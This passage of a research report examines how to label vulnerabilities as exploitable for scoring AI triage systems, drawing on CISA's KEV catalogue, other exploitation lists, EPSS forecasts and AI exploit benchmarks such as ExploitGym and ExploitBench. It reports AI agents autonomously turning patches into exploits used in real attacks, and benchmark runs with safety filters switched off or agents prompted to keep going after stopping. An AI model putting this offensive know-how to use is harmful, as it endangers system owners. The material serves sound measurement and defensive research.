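The experiment covers only errors in training labels. Suciu and colleagues scored every classifier on the original labels, which already lacked some exploits. When an evaluator tests an AI system's triage, the errors are in the labels used for scoring, and changing the training method can't remove them. The feature-specific result still suggests that an evaluator should check a sample of labels for each bug type and platform instead of assuming one error rate for all.

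### What a missing exploit means when AI can write one

Most of this evidence dates from when every exploit took a skilled person hours or weeks of work. AI has since made attempts take much less effort. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced many working exploits when given two hours per bug.

Attackers also use AI to exploit bugs soon after disclosure. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports on a system that Google found working without human involvement, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports its use in real attacks. According to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026), the system waited for widely used web applications to release security fixes. It worked out each flaw from what the fix had changed in the code, then wrote an exploit and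 launched it. Faisal reports that the time users have to install a patch before attacks begin is shrinking to hours.

Those targets were web applications, where an attacker rarely has to defeat defences such as address randomisation. The evidence for memory-safety bugs is less striking, because standard mitigations stopped most of Mythos Preview's ExploitGym exploits. Researchers are also automating work on disclosed bugs. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents a team of AI agents that starts from a CVE entry, and *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studies agents that reproduce Linux kernel bugs.

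When AI agents can attempt exploits at low cost, a missing exploit is less likely to mean that nobody tried. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) puts the number of new CVEs at about 248 a day. At two hours each, 21 agents running around the clock could attempt them all, not counting the work of rebuilding each vulnerable system. But attempts with the strongest models often use a lot of computing resources, and some models refuse the task on safety grounds. An exploit may therefore be missing because of a limited budget or a model's refusal.

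The other explanations still apply, and secrecy may matter more than before. According to Faisal, Google's researchers found the patch-reading system because its operators had left a server exposed. If the operators had secured it, the exploits might have stayed secret. Attackers have little reason to publish, and a defender who uses AI to exploit a bug privately may not publish either. The total number of exploits could grow much faster than the number of public ones, and the labelling rate would then fall.

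AI also adds to the number of bugs that nobody has examined closely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find. A labelling rate estimated from the 1999–2020 data may therefore be wrong for bugs disclosed in 2026. The absence of a public exploit for a given bug is informative only if capable people or AI systems tried to write one and would have published a working exploit. AI makes such attempts more likely, but it doesn't make successful exploits more likely to be published.

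## Records of exploitation in the wild

A public exploit shows that somebody built an attack, but not that anyone used it. Several organisations keep lists of bugs that attackers have used, and an evaluator can label every bug on such a list "exploitable". The best known is the KEV catalogue, which CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has kept since 2021. It had 1,807 entries on 30 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage*, which copies CISA's data every hour. Most of the positive labels are correct, and the main problem is that the list leaves out exploitable bugs.

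### How a bug enters the KEV catalogue

CISA decides what goes into its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, requires reliable evidence that attackers are using an exploit against real organisations. Anyone can suggest an entry by email. CISA employees validate the suggestions, according to *kev data*, the agency's public repository.

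CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for adding a bug to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The bug must have a CVE, there must be reliable evidence of exploitation, and affected organisations must have a clear way to respond, such as installing an update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, adds a fourth condition in *KEVology*, a 2026 report for the security company runZero. He writes that the bug must also matter to the US civilian government, which covers federal systems, the technology they commonly rely on, critical infrastructure and some allies' systems.

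CISA counts an attack as exploitation if somebody ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts also count, even if the target did not have the bug or was a honeypot (a decoy system that records attacks). Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count. CISA says that exploitability, which it defines as how easily an attacker could use a bug, "is not considered as criteria for inclusion".

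The c-ares exploit for ChromeOS and Project Zero's Dolby exploit each proved that a bug was exploitable, but under these rules neither would qualify a bug for the KEV catalogue. A failed attack on a decoy could qualify a bug, so a KEV entry is slightly weaker proof of exploitability than a working exploit, although attackers probably don't spend long on code that never succeeds.

Federal agencies used to have to fix every bug in the catalogue by a deadline. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that sets the urgency of a fix from four factors: whether the bug is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they would gain. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that it revokes the 2021 directive. The conditions for entering the catalogue seem much the same. According to a CISA alert from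 June, reposted by thenote.app, a bug still needs a CVE, proof of exploitation and clear mitigation guidance.

CISA has since added bugs much faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 152 additions between August and 27 November, compared with 72 in the same period of 2025. Attackers may have exploited more bugs, or CISA may have received more reports. CISA may also be more willing to list a bug now that a listing alone no longer sets the deadline. An evaluator can't tell from the counts which of these caused the increase, and so should not assume that bugs from 2025 and 2026 were labelled at the same rate.

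### What a KEV entry was meant to signal

Beardsley describes the catalogue as a tool for deciding what to patch, not a complete list of exploited bugs or a ranking of the worst ones. When Beardsley wrote, more than 100 federal agencies had to act on each listing, which made each entry "a million-dollar bug". A mistaken entry would have wasted public money and damaged CISA's reputation. CISA therefore had good reason to wait for firm evidence. Waiting keeps false positives rare but leaves some exploited bugs out of the catalogue.

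CVE-2022-21894, known as BlackLotus, is one of the exploited bugs missing from CISA's catalogue. Beardsley says it is missing because there is no simple fix that CISA could order agencies to apply. A dataset built only from the catalogue would label this bug "not exploitable" because it is hard to fix.

The entries also cover very different kinds of attack. Beardsley found that 483 of the 1,488 entries in January 2026 (32%) were bugs that an attacker can use over a network, without a login or any action by the victim, to do serious damage to a system's integrity. He relied on CVSS metrics, so any mistakes the assessors made could affect the count.

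Of three memory-safety entries from December 2025, only an out-of-bounds write in WatchGuard's Firebox firewall passed Beardsley's test. A use-after-free in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, failed because the victim has to act first, such as by visiting a malicious page. A bug in the MongoDB database failed because it only lets a stranger read leftover heap memory. The catalogue also includes Heartbleed, which only leaks memory as well. An evaluator who defines exploitability as code execution has to check what each bug allows before using these labels.

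A listing date is also a poor guide to when a bug became exploitable. Beardsley found that widely available exploit tools often existed days, weeks or years before CISA added the bug. In August 2026 CISA added two bugs with CVE numbers from 2015 (compliancehub.wiki, 2026). A test set built from the catalogue in July would have recorded both as negatives.

### From exploitable to listed

An exploitable bug appears in CISA's catalogue only if an attacker chooses it over other bugs, the software is common enough to matter to CISA, somebody notices and reports the attack, and the bug has a CVE and a remedy. These conditions exclude bugs in some kinds of software much more often than in others. If a fuzzer finds two exploitable crashes, one in an image-parsing library and one in a network appliance such as a firewall, they may therefore have very different chances of being listed.

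| Filter | Image-parsing library | Network appliance |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker chooses the bug | The attacker must tailor an exploit to a program that uses the library and get a malicious image to it | The attacker can often reach the device directly from the internet, and it guards a whole network |
| The software matters to CISA | Popular libraries qualify, but users may not know which products contain them | Government agencies and large companies buy these devices |
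| Somebody notices and reports the attack | The image may go to only a few people, and a failed attempt looks like an ordinary crash | Honeypots can imitate the device, and investigators examine it after a break-in |
| The bug has a CVE and a remedy | Maintainers may fix the crash without requesting a CVE | The vendor usually requests a CVE once it knows of attacks |

The Ivanti overflow described earlier nearly failed the last filter, because it got a CVE only after attackers had exploited it. If they had chosen another bug, this one would probably not appear in any dataset built from CVEs.

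Multiplying the chances of passing each filter, given that the bug passed the earlier ones, gives the labelling rate *c*. With invented chances of 5%, 80%, 20% and 50% for the library:

*c* = 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.004, or 0.4%

With chances of 40%, 95%, 50% and 80% for the appliance:

*c* = 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.152, or about 15%

Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 exploitable library bugs and 1,000 exploitable appliance bugs, and correctly calls them all exploitable. Its true precision is 100% on both, but scoring it against the catalogue would give 0.4% on the libraries and 15% on the appliances.

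### Other lists of exploited bugs

Other organisations' lists use different rules, and most have no equivalent of CISA's relevance condition. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a web page that combines several lists, compared five of them on 27 September 2026.

| List | Entries | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previdian | 2,803 | Public reports |
| CISA's KEV catalogue | 1,726 | Reports from vendors |
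| Shadowserver | 1,307 | Attacks on its own honeypots |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 56 | Reports from incident response teams |
| CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre | 25 | Mixed, with evidence recorded for eight entries |

The evidence column describes each list only roughly. For example, GCVE lists the same type of evidence for all 1,726 CISA entries, but Beardsley also mentions incident responders, infrastructure operators and, in rare cases, confidential government observations.

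The five lists contain 3,135 different bugs, and 2,387 of them appear on more than one list. The lists partly copy one another, so an evaluator who requires two lists to agree may be counting one report twice. GCVE found that 49% of the shared bugs had the same date on each list, often because one list had taken the date from another. By 30 November ENISA's list had grown to 92 entries, of which 72 were also in CISA's catalogue. 0dayNews warns that these are not independent confirmations, because ENISA's records can carry CISA's own tag.

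The type of evidence is more useful than the number of lists. For 58% of the 3,135 bugs, the only evidence is reports. The rest have at least one first-hand observation, such as an attack on a honeypot. Such an observation proves that somebody sent an exploit, but not that it would have worked on a real system. Honeypots mostly record attacks on services that anyone can reach over the internet. They don't open image files that arrive in a private message, so even a much larger honeypot network would miss most attacks on an image library.

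VulnCheck's list is also broader than CISA's. VulnCheck doesn't require a patch or any link to the US government, and Beardsley notes that it sometimes lists a bug before CISA does. VulnCheck counted 884 bugs exploited in 2025 (longform.social, 2026), while CISA added 245 to its list that year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports another 495 in the first half of 2026.

VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 against its canaries, which are real vulnerable machines that it runs to attract attacks. Only 12 of the 61, about 20%, were in CISA's catalogue when Garrity wrote. The rate may differ for other bugs because the canaries attract only certain kinds of attack, and CISA may have added some of the 61 later. Even so, the result suggests that the last filters alone remove many exploited bugs.

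The largest count comes from Empirical Security, a company that develops models for predicting exploitation. In *Empirical Foundation*, the company reports watching more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, about ten times as many as CISA lists. It warns that even this count is too low, because a lack of observed activity "only means we did not see it".

Narrowly targeted attacks are the easiest to miss. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited CVEs never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, or one in 5,000. If attackers use a bug against one organisation in 5,000, a security company monitoring 1,000 randomly chosen organisations has an 82% chance of seeing no attack (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Cyentia could measure only the exploited bugs that somebody had detected, so the typical exploited bug may be used against even fewer organisations.

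### The claim that KEV misses 88% of exploits

In November 2025 the security company Miggo published a much larger estimate of what the KEV catalogue leaves out. *Missing 88% of Exploits* examined more than 24,000 vulnerabilities in GitHub's database of open-source security advisories and matched 572 exploits to them. Of the CVEs with exploits, 88% were not in the catalogue. BetaNews repeated the claim in its headline, *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*, and reported Miggo's conclusion that organisations need AI-driven defences that work while software is running.

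Jericho (2026), in *Miggo, KEV, and FUD; They Still Don’t Get It*, objects that Miggo misunderstood CISA's catalogue. Jericho is right about what Miggo counted, because the 572 were public exploits and CISA lists a bug only after somebody has used an exploit in an attack. Miggo concedes that a public exploit "doesn't guarantee that an exploit attempt has occurred". If nobody had used the exploits for the absent bugs, CISA would have been right to leave them all out. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of attacks that CISA missed.

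But the figure matters to anyone who uses the catalogue to label exploitability. If all 572 exploits worked and each belonged to a different bug, the catalogue would label 12% of those bugs as exploitable and give about 500 a negative label. The percentage would probably be lower across all exploitable bugs in the sample, because attackers are less likely to target bugs without a public exploit.

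Neither assumption is safe because many supposed exploits on GitHub don't work. Open-source advisories also include many web flaws, so 12% is not a reliable estimate for memory-safety bugs.

### Forecasts of exploitation

An evaluator could try to fill the gaps with predictions. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes and updates daily, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, EPSS's machine-learning model combines many decision trees and uses about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases, threat reports and collections of PoCs.

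EPSS is reasonably good at predicting which vulnerabilities will be exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) compares versions 4 and 5 on how well they rank exploited bugs above the rest. On this measure, random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

EPSS scores forecast attacks, so they are not labels for exploitability. A score can fall because attackers have moved on to other bugs, even though the faulty code is as exploitable as before. In GCVE's comparison, only half of the bugs in CISA's catalogue had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more, and 4% scored below 0.01. The low scores are consistent with the catalogue, because a bug that attackers used in 2022 may well go unused next month.

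The forecasts also have the same gaps as the attack records, because models of this kind learn from exploitation that somebody observed. Empirical Security's *The Empirical Global Model*, which describes a separate model, states that most of the company's exploitation data come from network detections. A model trained on such data will tend to give low scores to bugs whose attacks leave little trace on a network, such as those in image libraries. If an evaluator used the scores as labels, an AI system would lose points for recognising that such a bug is exploitable.

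In May 2025 NIST proposed a related measure for likely exploited vulnerabilities (LEV). It uses a bug's past EPSS scores to estimate the probability that attackers have already exploited it. In simplified form, with *e*₁ to *e*ₙ as the scores at the start of each 30-day period:

LEV = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ)

A bug that scored 0.02 in each of 12 periods would have an LEV of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. So a bug that scores low every month can still have a fair chance of having been exploited. The formula treats the periods as independent, which is doubtful, because whatever deters attackers from using a bug in one month will often deter them in the next.

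LEV could help an evaluator find bugs that are missing from the attack records and deserve a closer look. But it estimates whether attackers used a bug, not whether they could have, so an exploitable bug that never interested anyone should have a low LEV, just like one that nobody could exploit.

### AI-discovered bugs in the attack records

In July 2026 Garrity used VulnCheck's list to check whether attackers were exploiting bugs that AI had helped find. The sample combined Garrity's record of bugs credited to Anthropic with a collection from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of the 1,061 bugs, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed as exploited, and VulnCheck had seen four of those used against its canaries.

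Garrity found a similar exploitation rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 and concluded that AI-discovered bugs do not seem more likely to be exploited than others. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) presented the finding as a counterpoint to warnings of a "vulnpocalypse", a flood of new bugs that attackers exploit on a large scale.

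The two rates are not directly comparable. The 1.4% is the number of bugs added to VulnCheck's list in those six months divided by the number of CVEs published then, but many of the added bugs had older CVEs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports the time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation.

| Time from CVE to evidence of exploitation | Bugs | Share |
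|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 116 | 23% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

For more than 60% of these bugs, evidence of exploitation appeared over a month after publication. Many of the AI-discovered bugs are probably recent, so attackers have had little time to exploit them and researchers have had little time to notice any attacks. Garrity makes the same point about new CVEs in general and expects more evidence to appear.

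Garrity also reports that Anthropic had announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding bugs with AI, but that only 126 had a published CVE by then. One of the 126 had confirmed exploitation. Dividing that one bug by 23,019 would give a misleading exploitation rate, because a finding without a CVE can't enter CISA's catalogue and is hard to track in any other list. Many of the bugs were also still private, so attackers couldn't learn about them from a published report.

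In an analysis of disclosure and exploitation statistics published on 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. This is compatible with Garrity's findings, because attackers can move faster on the bugs they choose and still ignore nearly all the others. Garrity also found that exploitation was getting faster, with the median time from a CVE's publication to its listing falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Over the same period, the number of bugs exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200 per half-year.

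Like the lists, Google's counts can miss exploitation. In its report on zero-days (bugs that attackers exploit before a patch exists) in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its figures cover the exploitation it tracks and may not reflect all exploitation.

The 1.3% is therefore compatible with almost any number of exploitable bugs. It is the product of two unknown quantities, the share of the 1,061 bugs that are exploitable and the labelling rate:

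share with recorded attacks = share exploitable × *c*

| If this share is exploitable | Exploitable bugs | Labelling rate needed to give 14 recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 | 66% |
| 20% | 212 | 6.6% |
| 80% | 849 | 1.6% |

All three rows fit Garrity's data equally well. The first seems the least likely, because attackers would have had to use two-thirds of the exploitable bugs, and somebody would have had to catch them each time, within what was probably a short period. The attack records don't show which of the other two is closer to the truth, only that at least 14 bugs were exploitable, assuming that the recorded exploits work. Narrowing the range would require trying to exploit a sample of the other 1,047.

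## Labels made by attempting the exploit

If nobody has recorded an exploit or an attack for a bug, an evaluator can have somebody try to exploit it. The attempt runs on a private copy of the target that holds a secret, such as a random string in a file that only an administrator can read. An attacker who returns the right secret must have broken in, and a program can check it, so nobody has to judge how serious the crash looked. Most attempts fail, but a success gives the strongest kind of positive label, because the evaluator set up the target and so knows the build, the mitigations, the attacker's starting access and the effect.

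### Google's reward programmes

Google's kernelCTF rewards outside researchers for exploiting the Linux kernel. CTF stands for "capture the flag", and the flag is a secret that the exploit must retrieve. Entries include a working exploit, a detailed write-up, the kernel image and the build settings, so other people can rerun the exploit under the original conditions. Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's bugs from kernelCTF. Google runs a similar programme, v8CTF, for Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Lee and Brumley, v8CTF pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of each bug in each deployed version.

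These programmes produce reliable positive labels but no negative ones, because researchers choose bugs they expect to exploit and have nothing to submit if they fail. AI agents can work through a whole list of bugs, including ones that no researcher would have picked, and record every failure.

### How ExploitGym checks an exploit

ExploitGym's 898 bugs come from 161 open-source projects (520 bugs), the V8 engine (185) and the Linux kernel (193). Developers had already patched all of them. For each bug, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a written description and a PoC, but not the patch. It then has two hours to retrieve the flag from a separate copy of the target.

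Wang and colleagues first had to rebuild the open-source programs, because the original fuzzing builds contained sanitizers, which prevent exploitation by stopping a program at its first memory error. The team also removed ways for an agent to capture the flag without using a memory-safety bug. For example, it dropped programs that run scripts with access to system commands.

An agent that captures the flag has run code it should not have been able to run, but it may not have used the intended bug. Old software usually has other flaws, and some are easier to exploit. A second AI agent therefore reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit relied on that bug.

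| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Without the judge, Mythos Preview's attempts would have labelled 25% of the bugs exploitable instead of 17%, with no evidence for the extra 69 labels. When the team read the records of such attempts, it found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. In rarer cases, the agent decided that the intended bug was not exploitable and looked for another, but a check based only on the flag would still label the intended bug exploitable.

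An evaluator should also label the 69 bugs "untested" rather than "not exploitable", because an agent has little reason to keep working on the original bug once it has the flag.

The judge can be wrong too. Two of the researchers checked 58 successful attempts by hand and compared their answers with those of a GPT-5.5 judge and a Claude Opus 4.6 judge. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58. The Claude judge agreed on 56 and accepted the other two even though they had exploited a different bug. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag, and people settled the 6% of cases where the judges disagreed. But only the Claude judge scored the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

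That judge wrongly accepted two (7%) of the 28 exploits that had used another bug. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, although a sample of 28 is too small for a precise estimate.

ExploitGym measures what AI agents can work out for themselves, so under the judge's instructions, an attempt that reproduces a known public exploit does not count as a success. But a copied exploit that works still shows that the crash is exploitable. An evaluator who turns benchmark results into labels should find out why each attempt failed before recording a "no".

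### More attempts, more positive labels

The number of bugs with a positive label depends on how many attempts an evaluator counts. In the table below, 190 comes from the overlaps Wang and colleagues report between models. The last row adds longer runs by two of the models.

| Attempts counted | Bugs exploited | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, two hours per bug | 15 | 2% |
| Mythos Preview, two hours per bug | 157 | 17% |
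| All seven models, two hours per bug | 190 | 21% |
| All of these plus six-hour runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 239 | 27% |

Every row covers the same bugs. If a triage system had called exactly the 239 bugs in the last row exploitable, its precision against Mythos Preview's two-hour labels would have been 66%, even though all 239 had working exploits.

Adding a weaker model can also help. GPT-5.5 had fewer successes than Mythos Preview but exploited 29 bugs that Mythos Preview did not. Another four bugs were exploited only by models with far fewer successes. Each model had a single two-hour attempt at each bug, so some of these differences may be luck.

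An evaluator cannot assume that the remaining bugs are unexploitable once successes level off. In the longer runs, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and gained almost nothing in the remaining five and a half hours. At least 239 of the bugs were exploitable, so its successes levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability.

The success rate also depends on which bugs an evaluator starts with. Anthropic had Mythos Preview work from recent security patches instead of a benchmark, and it built working exploits for eight of 18 Firefox patches (44%) and eight of 21 Windows kernel patches (38%). Both rates are more than double its rate in ExploitGym. Within ExploitGym, agents did better on V8 bugs reported by people than on those found by Google's fuzzing service. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people reporting bugs with a clearer security impact.

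AI attempts cost more than downloading a score but much less than the eight person-weeks that Project Zero spent on the Dolby flaw. GPT-5.5's runs cost an average of $34.55 per bug, so labelling the whole benchmark would cost about $31,000, or roughly $260 for each success.

### Results with mitigations switched on

All these counts come from runs with standard mitigations disabled, and most of the exploits failed when the team switched the mitigations on. With mitigations on, the paper reports 37 successes on open-source bugs, 20 on V8 bugs and 12 on kernel bugs. These figures are sums over the agents, so a bug that two agents exploited counts twice, and the number of distinct bugs may be below the total of 69.

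| Target | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Sum | Possible number of different bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs | 25 | 10 | 2 | 37 | 25–37 |
| V8 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 17–20 |
| Linux kernel | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 8–12 |
| Total | 45 | 21 | 3 | 69 | 50–69 |

The other four models never succeeded with mitigations on, so between 50 and 69 different bugs, or 6% to 8% of the benchmark, have a positive label under these conditions.

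The true share is probably higher, because the team repeated only the attempts that had succeeded without mitigations. A bug that took more than two hours to exploit without mitigations was never retried with them on. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, because an agent that exploits a bug once will not necessarily do it again.

How effective a mitigation appears depends on the attacker. With V8's mitigations on, Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes, while GPT-5.5 kept three of 27 and GPT-5.4 kept none of 15. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the mitigations stopped every exploit. A label of "not exploitable with mitigations on" therefore needs to specify the attacker as well as the mitigations.

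### Failures on bugs known to be exploitable

A failed attempt is easiest to interpret when somebody else has already exploited the bug. ExploitGym's kernel bugs come from two sources. Those from kernelCTF each have a working human exploit, so if an agent fails on one, labeling it "not exploitable" is wrong. The others come from Google's syzbot fuzzing service, and for many of them nobody knows whether an exploit is possible, so the same label could be right or wrong.

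Across both groups, GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel bugs, Mythos Preview exploited 12, and the other models had two successes between them. Even if no two agents exploited the same bug, 81% of the bugs went unexploited in the two-hour runs. Some of these failures must be false negatives unless the successes included every kernelCTF bug.

Wang and colleagues report the kernel results as one total, without a success rate for each group. Separate rates would be useful to an evaluator, because the success rate on known exploitable bugs is a direct estimate of the labelling rate *c*. If an agent exploited 15 of 100 kernelCTF bugs, for instance, *c* would be about 15% for bugs of that kind, and an evaluator could use this to correct for failed attempts on the other kernel bugs.

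The estimate would probably be too high for syzbot bugs. Researchers submit bugs to kernelCTF because they managed to exploit them, so the collection favours bugs that suit exploitation. The published write-ups could also help a model that saw them in training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of kernel bugs, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The resulting exploits still prove the bugs are exploitable, but the model would be less likely to succeed on an equally difficult bug that nobody had written about.

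The label also depends on the conditions of the attempt. One of ExploitGym's kernel mitigations restricts user namespaces, a feature that gives ordinary programs access to more of the kernel's code. With the restriction on, an attacker may be unable to reach the faulty code, so a "not exploitable" label based on an agent's failure could be correct even for a kernelCTF bug.

Many attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the bug. For safety reasons, GPT-5.4 refused to continue on 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 on 23. The two strongest models ran out of time on 24% and 36% of their attempts.

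OpenAI had switched off its safety filters for this research. When the team switched them back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any bug, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked the agent before it used any tools. An evaluator using the filtered version would have given a negative label to all 120 bugs that the model could exploit without the filters.

### A ladder in place of yes or no

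Partial results can make a failed attempt more informative. ExploitBench records which of its 16 capabilities an agent demonstrated on each of 41 V8 bugs, with V8's normal mitigations on. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per bug. Each run had up to 300 turns, where a turn is one model response and the action it requests. A bug counts towards a level if the model demonstrated at least one of that level's capabilities in any run. The table splits the top level into its two capabilities.

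| Capability | How the grader checks it | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | Records which lines ran | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the bug | Compares the vulnerable build with the fixed one | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Primitives inside V8's sandbox | Sets challenges with random values | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Primitives over the whole process | Sets challenges with random values | 21 | 2 | 0 |
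| Redirecting execution | Checks for a jump to a random address | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Running arbitrary code | Checks for an action that only injected code could perform | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ladder separates Mythos Preview's 23 failures, which would all look the same under a yes-or-no label for code execution. The model gained primitives over the whole process on three of those bugs, primitives only inside the sandbox on another 14, and none on the remaining six. An evaluator who wants a label for a lesser effect, such as leaking data from outside the sandbox, can use the ladder's lower capabilities directly.

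The levels also correspond roughly to how urgently people fix bugs. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, says a security team would typically request a fix for a reproducible crash but not make it a high priority. Primitives over the whole process make the fix a high priority, and a full exploit requires an immediate patch. A triage system that rates a bug one level too low makes a smaller mistake than one that dismisses it, and graded labels let an evaluator score the difference.

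A low level is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do. The second level can also be misleading for bugs in V8's compilers, which turn JavaScript into machine code. These bugs make the compiler produce wrong code, which seldom causes an immediate crash. A triage rule that requires a crash would miss them, even though Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code using three such bugs.

Every check in ExploitBench is a fixed program rather than an AI judge. Among other safeguards against cheating, the grader runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs agree. Agents submitted 429 files with hardcoded memory addresses, and none received credit for those addresses. The same rule rejects exploits that work only some of the time, which an evaluator may want to count, as with Metasploit's less reliable modules.

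ExploitBench is also stricter than ExploitGym about what counts as running code. It requires the injected code to run on the main thread, where a web page's script would run, while ExploitGym accepts any route that captures the flag. An exploit could therefore pass ExploitGym's test but fail ExploitBench's.

Lee and Brumley argue that their checks are tied to the intended bug by design and need no judge. This is clear for the second level, where the grader compares the vulnerable and fixed builds, but less clear for the higher levels, where the grader runs its challenges on the vulnerable build and might give credit for a different bug in the same old version of V8. An evaluator could test for this by running the finished exploit on the fixed build, where it would still work only if the agent had used another bug.

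CVE-2024-0519 shows how much can depend on the level an evaluator chooses. Attackers had exploited this V8 bug, but nobody had published a working PoC. According to an ExploitBench case study quoted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026), outside researchers tried and failed for a year to reproduce the bug before Mythos Preview succeeded. Bugcrowd cites the result as evidence that the model was not just remembering a published exploit.

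The case study credits Mythos Preview with exploiting CVE-2024-0519, but this does not seem to mean a full exploit. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) lists the bugs on which the model executed arbitrary code in at least one of six runs, three with extra prompting and three without. The list includes neither CVE-2024-0519 nor CVE-2024-7965, for which Bugcrowd credits the model with the first exploit on the processors used in most PCs.

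The labels for CVE-2024-0519 therefore conflict. The bug is positive in the attack records, unlabelled in collections of public exploits and negative on ExploitBench's test for arbitrary code. An evaluator who used only that test would label the bug "not exploitable" even though attackers had exploited it. The ladder does record that the model triggered the bug.

### When an agent decides that a bug is not exploitable

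Some negative labels come from an agent's judgment rather than a long failed attempt. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give up on bugs they judged non-exploitable. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 minutes of its two hours, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. Its failures are untested triage verdicts, so using them to score another triage system would only show how often the two systems' guesses agree.

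Kang and colleagues tested the effect of making an agent continue after it tries to stop. They ran two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench with a limit of 2,000 turns. Without intervention, DeepSeek ended 97% of its runs before the limit and MiMo ended 93%. In a second set of runs, a program prompted the agent to keep working each time it tried to stop. The average number of capabilities per run, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo.

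During these longer runs, the model periodically summarised its work so that it could continue with a shorter record. It often declared a capability impossible in these summaries, and did so at least once in 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 49% of MiMo's. Kang and colleagues then checked whether the model later achieved that capability in the same run.

| | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Capability reached after the agent had called it impossible | 10.6% | 13.7% |
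| Capability reached in runs without that verdict | 21.8% | 28.7% |

The verdicts contain some information, since agents reached a capability about half as often after calling it impossible as they did in runs without a verdict. But this comparison overstates how informative the verdicts are, because the researchers counted only successes after the verdict in runs that had one, while in the other runs they counted every success, including easy ones that came before the agent had written any summary.

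The 10.6% and 13.7% are also minimum error rates. They count only the 43 cases for DeepSeek and 18 for MiMo in which the agent proved its own verdict wrong by reaching the capability. A better attacker might have reached it in other cases too. Each verdict concerned a single capability, such as reading any address in memory, so the figures don't directly measure how often agents misjudge a whole bug. Another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, extracted the verdicts from the summaries. Two of the researchers checked 50 of its answers and rated 92% fully correct.

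The researchers also tried to stop the verdicts from discouraging later work. Their method restarts the agent from a fresh summary when the agent repeatedly tries to stop, and instructs the model to record any claim of impossibility as unproven. They tested it on the 21 bugs that Mythos Preview had exploited to run arbitrary code. DeepSeek ran arbitrary code on two of them and MiMo on five, although neither had done so on any when it could stop on its own.

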